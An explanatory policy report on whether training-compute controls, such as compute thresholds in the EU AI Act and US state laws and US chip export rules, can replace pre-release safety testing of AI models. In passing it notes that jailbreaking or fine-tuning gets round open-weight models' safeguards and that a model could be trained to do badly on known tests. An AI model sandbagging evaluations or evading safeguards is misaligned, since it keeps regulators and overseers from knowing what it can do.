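# Training-compute controls as a substitute for safety evaluation before AI models are released

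## What a release gate does, and the argument for controlling training instead

A release gate is a rule that a developer may release an AI model only after tests show that its dangerous abilities are absent or adequately safeguarded. Training-compute controls apply earlier, by restricting the chips or the amount of computation that a developer can use to train a model. The case for relying on these controls instead of a gate starts from one weakness of gates, which is that a developer can publish a model without ever submitting it for testing.

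### Training, weights and release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. To train the model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, has the program predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, train the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. These stages take far less computation than the initial "pre-training", according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. So anyone who has the finished weights can change the model's behavior with a small fraction of the computation used to create it.

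A model is closed if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text and get text back, and the developer can log requests, block answers, ban an account or switch the model off. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and modify it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others run on a personal device.

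Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because they are a file that can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once copies are on machines the developer doesn't know about, nobody can collect them. Safeguards are also unreliable after publication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that users can get around them by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that it fails to refuse.

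In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Little was at stake in that test, but people would have copied the weights in the same way if the missed test had concerned biological weapons.

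### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a quantity and not a speed; *The role of compute thresholds* compares it to the distance a car has traveled. A standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

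Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, all active, on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish in three and a half days. If both the model and the dataset were ten times larger, training would take a hundred times as much compute, and the same chips would need most of a year. Generating a 1,000-token reply with the smaller model takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, one six-billionth of its training compute.

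The formula covers only pre-training and leaves out failed experiments and later fine-tuning. Most published estimates have the same limitation, and there is no agreed standard for what to count.

### What a gate does

A gate begins with a test before release, in which the developer or a government laboratory gives the model tasks that stand in for serious harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Testers who want to know the model's full ability switch off its safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests done this way by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Testing is meant to catch jumps in ability like the one the institute found on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed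 run.

Next, someone has to act on the result. A looser gate only delays the release of a model that fails. Under a strict gate, the developer must either hold the model back until it has safeguards that work or release it on conditions, for instance only as a closed model and only to vetted customers.

The test also produces information for people other than the developer. If network defenders learn in advance that models can now break into a well-defended system, they can start patching. This warning may be the most useful thing a gate provides when the model will be released anyway.

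The current American arrangement resembles a release gate but is weaker. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2, 2026. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

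The order provides for testing and for sharing some of the results, but hardly at all for holding a model back. Participation is voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), and the text rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the testing. The White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

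### Where a gate fails

Making the gate mandatory would fix the American part of this problem, but it would not apply to a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou. According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and others have kept releasing open models, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, although observers have predicted since early 2025 that China's government would push its companies toward closed ones.

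The other difficulty is time. Open-weight models match the abilities of closed models after a lag. For cyber abilities, the AI Security Institute measured this lag at four to seven months, and Barry found six to seven in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If a gate catches a dangerous ability in a closed model and stops the release, defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone can download the same ability. Blocking the closed model lengthens that period only to the extent that open-weight developers needed its outputs to train on.

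Half a year is useful if the defense is a software patch, but much less useful in biology. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic-level virus, whereas defending against one would take years even in the best case.

One reply is to extend the gate to open models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should face the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. Amodei similarly supports mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. But he concedes that such testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese Communist Party agreed to it. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Webster's reading of a July speech by Xi Jinping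 gives that hope some support, since the speech paired encouragement of open source with a demand for "security and controllability". Still, a gate that depends on Beijing's agreement doesn't solve the original problem, because it works only on those who consent.

### The argument for substitution

Controlling training looks attractive at this point because it seems to need nobody's consent. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

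1. Advanced AI chips are physical and countable, and few firms make them.
2. Training a model with dangerous abilities takes a run so large that it needs many of these chips.
3. So a government that controls the supply can prevent the run, whether or not the developer agrees.
4. Nobody can release a model that nobody has trained, and nobody has to test it.
5. Therefore denying chips stops dangerous models without the developer's consent and without a reliable test.

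The first premise is well supported. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defends it most fully. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy with almost no effort once it is out. A chip in use by one person is unavailable to everyone else, and whoever holds it can cut a user off. Large clusters also draw so much power that they are hard to hide. In the early 2020s, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. Barnett still finds the supply chain extremely concentrated in 2026, but adds that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips that have already been sold. Amodei describes chip smuggling into China as "rampant".

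The argument depends more on the second premise, which is also the weaker one. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model, one of the most capable at its date, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip) to train and only a few to run. A government that wants to control AI through chips therefore has to act during training, because afterward a handful of machines is enough, and nobody can monitor every handful. But the premise holds only for a time, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites. A training run that needs a vast cluster today may need a modest one before long.

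The premise also assumes that large models are the dangerous ones. More compute lowers a model's prediction error smoothly, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are mostly an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, but the article argues that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a car crashes. Some dangerous models also need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues list narrow models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their own approach.

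The third step holds only for developers who depend on the controlled supply. An export ban does not affect an American company that buys its chips lawfully and then publishes its model's weights.

The argument's strength is its fourth step. Tests can miss things, and a model trained at a larger scale than any before it may have abilities that nobody thought to look for. A control that doesn't rely on tests avoids that failure completely, but it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

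None of these writers defends a conclusion this strong. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment must be *supplemented* by rules on development. Amodei supports withholding chips mainly to keep authoritarian states from overtaking the United States, says it helps only "indirectly" against misuse of open models, and also asks for mandatory testing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work "only at the right chokepoints". Barnett comes closest to substitution, arguing that a successful regime would most likely have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, but the regime Barnett describes involves much more than withholding chips.

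### Three instruments

People often discuss "compute controls" as one policy. There are at least three, and they fail in different ways.

Denying chips means that a government blocks sales of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers or countries. The government needs authority over the sellers but not over the developer. The restriction depends on who the buyer is, regardless of what the buyer trains.

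When a law attaches duties to a compute threshold, developers whose training runs exceed it must, for example, notify a regulator, run safety tests or report incidents. European law and several American laws and bills have used such thresholds. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a threshold is an easy way to pick out the few models worth examining. *The role of compute thresholds* argues that thresholds should serve only as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. This kind of threshold cannot replace a release gate, because testing is one of the duties it triggers. It also binds only developers whom the law can reach.

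Banning training above a compute cap is the most demanding option. In the regime Barnett describes, states prohibit training runs over the cap, move all large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers do more with less compute. Each state must also let its rivals verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

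### Five questions for any training control

The answers to five questions determine whether one of these instruments can substitute for a release gate. A well-run mandatory gate does well on four of them, so doing better on the fifth is not enough for a substitute.

1. Does the control act before weights are public? Anything later is too late for that model. A gate passes, provided the developer goes through it.
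2. Does it reach unwilling developers? This is where gates fail, and it is the whole attraction of controlling chips.
3. Can it separate dangerous models from harmless ones? A gate does so as well as its tests do. Compute is a proxy, and a chip ban looks only at the buyer.
4. Does it hold as methods improve? A test of what a model can do gives the same verdict however cheaply somebody trained it, though testers need harder tests as models get better. A limit on compute or chips loosens every time developers learn to get more ability from the same amount.
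5. Does anyone learn from it what a model can do? Hospitals, banks and power companies can prepare for an ability only if someone has measured it, and refusing to sell a chip measures nothing.

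## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union, California and New York have each written a compute threshold into law, and the United States had one in a presidential order from 2023 until 2025. Developers may train a model above these thresholds, but they must give a regulator or the public information about it and, in Europe, must also test it and reduce its risks.

### The European line at 10²⁵ FLOP

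The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose" models. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images. Its provider, usually the developer, must document it, summarize the training data and follow copyright law.

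The heavier duties start at a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must then run state-of-the-art evaluations, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, a model with 100 billion active parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

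A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting that it will, and must include its compute estimate and method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before the model is finished.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and Article 52 lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that it is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold too, and the Act lists better algorithms as one reason to do so. These provisions allow errors in classification to be corrected, but someone has to notice them first, and nobody has a duty to run the tests that would reveal them in models below the threshold.

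Providers of open-source models need not supply documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on their models, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. Article 53 excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption, so providers of open and closed models above 10²⁵ FLOP have the same duties. Providers of open models will find these duties harder to fulfill because they cannot monitor or block users.

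Someone who modifies a published model may also become a provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), which include an annex on counting training compute, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators decide case by case, but they generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier then takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

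Few modifications come near that size. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly 6 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth as much, yet fine-tuning is one way users get around a model's safeguards. The Commission could still find such a change significant, but it would not learn of the change from the compute figure.

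The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text generated by a model, counts toward the European total. The Act adds up the compute from all activities meant to make the model more capable before deployment, and lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

### What the Commission can enforce in December 2026

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act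 Implementation Milestones 2026*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, expanded the AI Office's powers.

The AI Office has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

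The European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", and it may not have the staff for much else. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

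The EU AI Act does not require providers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. It works more like product-safety law, where the company tests the product and the authority can recall it after release. A recall can work for a closed model, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The American line at 10²⁶ FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, was the first rule to use a compute threshold. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and required developers of models above it to report their training plans, adversarial test results and safety measures to the government. No known model had reached that threshold when *The role of compute thresholds* was published, but the European threshold already covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

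For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. The drafters evidently thought that the danger from a given amount of compute varied by field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's detailed reporting rule was still a proposal. But the 10²⁶ figure stayed in use, in a 2025 federal rule on exporting model weights and then in state law.

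California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Any developer of such a model must publish a basic transparency report by the time it deploys the model. "Deploy" includes letting other people copy or modify the model, so publishing weights counts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarize their assessments in the report.

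The California legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may call for further legislation. It therefore did not treat the compute threshold as a boundary between safe and dangerous models. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

New York started with a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as passed that June, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from one of these (trained on the larger model's outputs) if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical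 harm". This was the closest any of these laws came to requiring a safety check before release, although the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued afterward.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article, drops both the distillation clause and the bar on risky deployment, and adopts California's definition of a frontier model. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

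The lost distillation clause would mainly have covered large developers' distilled versions of their own models. The June 2025 text imposed duties only on a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model, and trained nothing else of note, would have had no duties even though its model counted as a frontier model.

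The final New York law forbids large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no test results.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequences of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 |
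| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; risk framework for large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

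### The dispute over using compute to select models

An office with 36 evaluators cannot examine every model. More than 200 models had already passed 10²³ FLOP of training compute when *The role of compute thresholds* appeared, so a regulator needs a low-effort way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), argue that compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability and risk, can be expressed as a number, is available early and can be checked by outsiders.

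*The role of compute thresholds*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, also argues for using compute to select which models to test, because selecting them by measured abilities has several weaknesses. A developer would learn whether the law applied only after paying for the training run. Evaluators have no standard method, so two of them may reach different answers about the same model. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, and showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. A high compute count also indicates that the developer can afford the tests. Estimates of Gemini Ultra's training cost run from $70 million to $290 million.

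Defenders of compute thresholds argue that outsiders could check a developer's compute, for instance against a cloud provider's billing records, but such checks are so far mostly hypothetical. The European and American thresholds have relied on what developers report about themselves, and no regulator has an independent technical means of verifying those reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

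Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds more broadly in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her argument, compares them with the birth-weight threshold doctors use to identify infants who need extra care. That threshold works because the link between low weight and harm is direct and well documented. The link between compute and harm is less certain. Capability also depends on cleaner data, fine-tuning and better model designs, and risk also depends on what the training data contained, how people use the model and what safety work went into it. Compute thresholds may therefore lead companies to manage their FLOP counts instead of their risks, and regulators to examine harmless large models while overlooking dangerous small ones.

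Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Its primer cites the fact that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But training compute depends as much on the number of training tokens as on the number of parameters, and Llama-3 is also the newer model. The comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but it doesn't show that compute is uninformative about models released at the same time.

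Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the remaining criticism. *The role of compute thresholds* describes compute as an imprecise indicator and recommends regular updates and additional criteria. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who defend the European threshold, would raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. In a second paper, *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds broad agreement in the literature that thresholds are useful for a first screening but inadequate on their own.

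The disagreement is partly about how much a law relies on the compute threshold. If the threshold only selects models for testing, the developer of a harmless model above it does some unnecessary work. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because that model may reach the public untested. If the threshold replaced testing, regulators would have no way to discover either mistake before release. Hooker's objection is a reason for caution about the current laws and a nearly decisive argument against a law that used compute as its only safeguard.

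### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up an estimated 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers now rely more on other methods, which the rules for counting compute treat unevenly.

The largest omission is in distillation, where most rules count the compute used to train the student model but not the compute used to train the teacher or generate its outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. A student's FLOP count can therefore be a poor guide to its capabilities.

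Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The European total includes this compute, the 2023 US order left it out, and the California and New York definitions do not mention it. Even the European wording may not cover newer practices. For Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, the developers had models generate entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading rules.

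The regulatory counts that Epoch AI examined also exclude all compute used to build reward models. These are separate models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage in which the developer strengthens behavior that earns high scores. Building one can involve generating and grading millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

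Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model itself counts toward the thresholds in California and New York as well as Europe. But a FLOP used at this stage can add far more ability than one used in pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, so that fraction is a guess, and part of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer before answering. But if the guess is even roughly right, adding the two kinds of compute together understates what the later training contributed.

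Casper and colleagues want to close many of these gaps by counting all the compute a developer spends on a project, including compute used for teacher models and abandoned training runs. Developers would file itemized reports that an auditor could check. Casper and colleagues criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that the count exclude discarded branches of development. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what narrow accounting can omit, since its reported cost of under $6 million for its V3 model left out the cost of a teacher model.

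They do allow one large exemption, under which a developer who downloads an open model would not have to count the compute used to build it, because that figure is often unknown and the model's abilities are already available to everyone. This makes sense for accounting, but a company that builds on a powerful open-weight model starts its compute count at zero. The California and New York laws have a similar effect. They require a "frontier developer" to have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so the duties do not pass to someone who fine-tunes a model that another company trained.

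A count of training compute also cannot include compute used after training ends. A developer or user can have a finished model reason for longer, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work with tools such as a web browser. *The role of compute thresholds* estimates that the gain from current enhancements after pre-training, including fine-tuning, equals that from 5 to 30 times more training compute. The EU's threshold rules do not address run-time compute, and neither did the 2023 US order, according to Ansari.

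Release tests have a similar problem, because testers have to decide how much run-time compute and which tools to give the model. They can at least choose a generous amount and observe the results. With an open-weight model, users may later run it with more compute than the testers did, and the developer cannot limit how much they use.

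## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

US export controls put duties on companies that sell chips, unlike the laws in Europe, California and New York, which put them on developers. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to sell the fastest AI chips to China. It has since changed which chips the controls cover, relaxed the rules for some of them, and extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

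### How the rules define a restricted chip

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of this exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep sharing results.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by making chips for China that fell below the rule's second threshold, for link speed. Its best chip at the time, the H100, had a performance score of about 15,800 and a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The H800 did AI calculations just as fast, but Nvidia cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule didn't cover it. Chinese companies could buy it legally for most of 2023, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on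 H800s.

BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 and kept the requirement for a license to sell to anyone in China. It described the revision as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The main test became total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same rating.

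Under the 2023 rule, any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, whatever its link speed. The rule also restricted some slower chips that had a high TPP for their size. Otherwise a buyer could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's and just under the 2,400 at which a second, lighter set of restrictions began. But TPP does not measure memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. A chip that generates text spends much of its time reading a model's weights from memory, so the H20 was good for running finished models, although it was poor for training.

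| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | License required since October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | License required since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | BIS presumes it will refuse a license |

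### The reversals of 2025 and the opening to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20 to China. In July it said it would grant licenses for the same chip, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and given countries BIS allocations measured in TPP. It also covered some model weights, a control that BIS has since rescinded. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*.

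BIS relaxed the China rules further on January 15, 2026. Until then, it had reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expected to refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory, is under both limits. Its sale could now be approved, although its TPP is more than three times the level that had triggered the 2023 restrictions. The January rule does, however, take account of memory, which the TPP test did not cover in the case of the H20.

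The conditions mostly protect the American supply of chips. The seller must show that exports will not delay orders from American customers, and it may ship to China no more than half of what it ships of the same chip to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

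### Chinese companies abroad

None of this prevented a Chinese company from using American chips in a third country. It could try to buy them there through a subsidiary, or it could rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

Since November 2023, sales of advanced AI chips had required a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, even if the buyer was located elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed as well, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A year later, on May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. The guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they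 already had.

Chinese developers could legally rent export-controlled AI chips over the internet until November 2026. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on the same chips that it could not import.

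BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately and BIS may revise it after public comment. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if they know the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips involved.

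Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's limit applies to a single data center or to a group of linked data centers that share work as a single unit. An operator that bought chips to serve other customers needs a license before using them to serve Chinese customers. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license, so they will not have to stop before mid-February 2027.

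The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### What 12 million TPP can train

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is a measure of computing speed, whereas the thresholds in European and American law are for total computation. Comparing them requires assumptions about how long a training run lasts and what fraction of the chips' top speed it achieves.

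With the H100 rated at 15,824, the limit equals about 760 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, which implies ratings of roughly 16,000 and 36,000. The H100's rating is easy to double by mistake, because Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for calculations in which half of the weights are zero. The export rules count only ordinary calculations.

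Dividing by 16 converts the limit back to operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

Training never achieves the full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) comes to

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A data center just under the limit could complete a run of that size in a little over four months. It would need about 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the California and New York laws.

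These figures are rough. The 90-day total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilization and about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 50%. Training with 8-bit numbers could in principle double the total, although utilization usually falls. The calculation also leaves out failed runs, experiments and any chips the company uses in China, which do not count toward the limit.

BIS says the rule prevents access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The arithmetic supports this for models at the frontier of late 2026, because training one under the limit would take ten years. But the limit still allows enough computing power to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and BIS will have to keep lowering it as training methods improve.

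### How much computing power China has, and how much got through

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a dataset of 500 large clusters and found that about 75% of their total performance in March 2025 was in the United States and 15% in China. However, the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. It also records each cluster's location rather than its users, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian.

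The ratio reflects the whole history of both countries' AI industries, including how much each has invested, so it does not isolate the effect of the export controls. Estimates of how many restricted chips reached Chinese users are more directly relevant but less certain.

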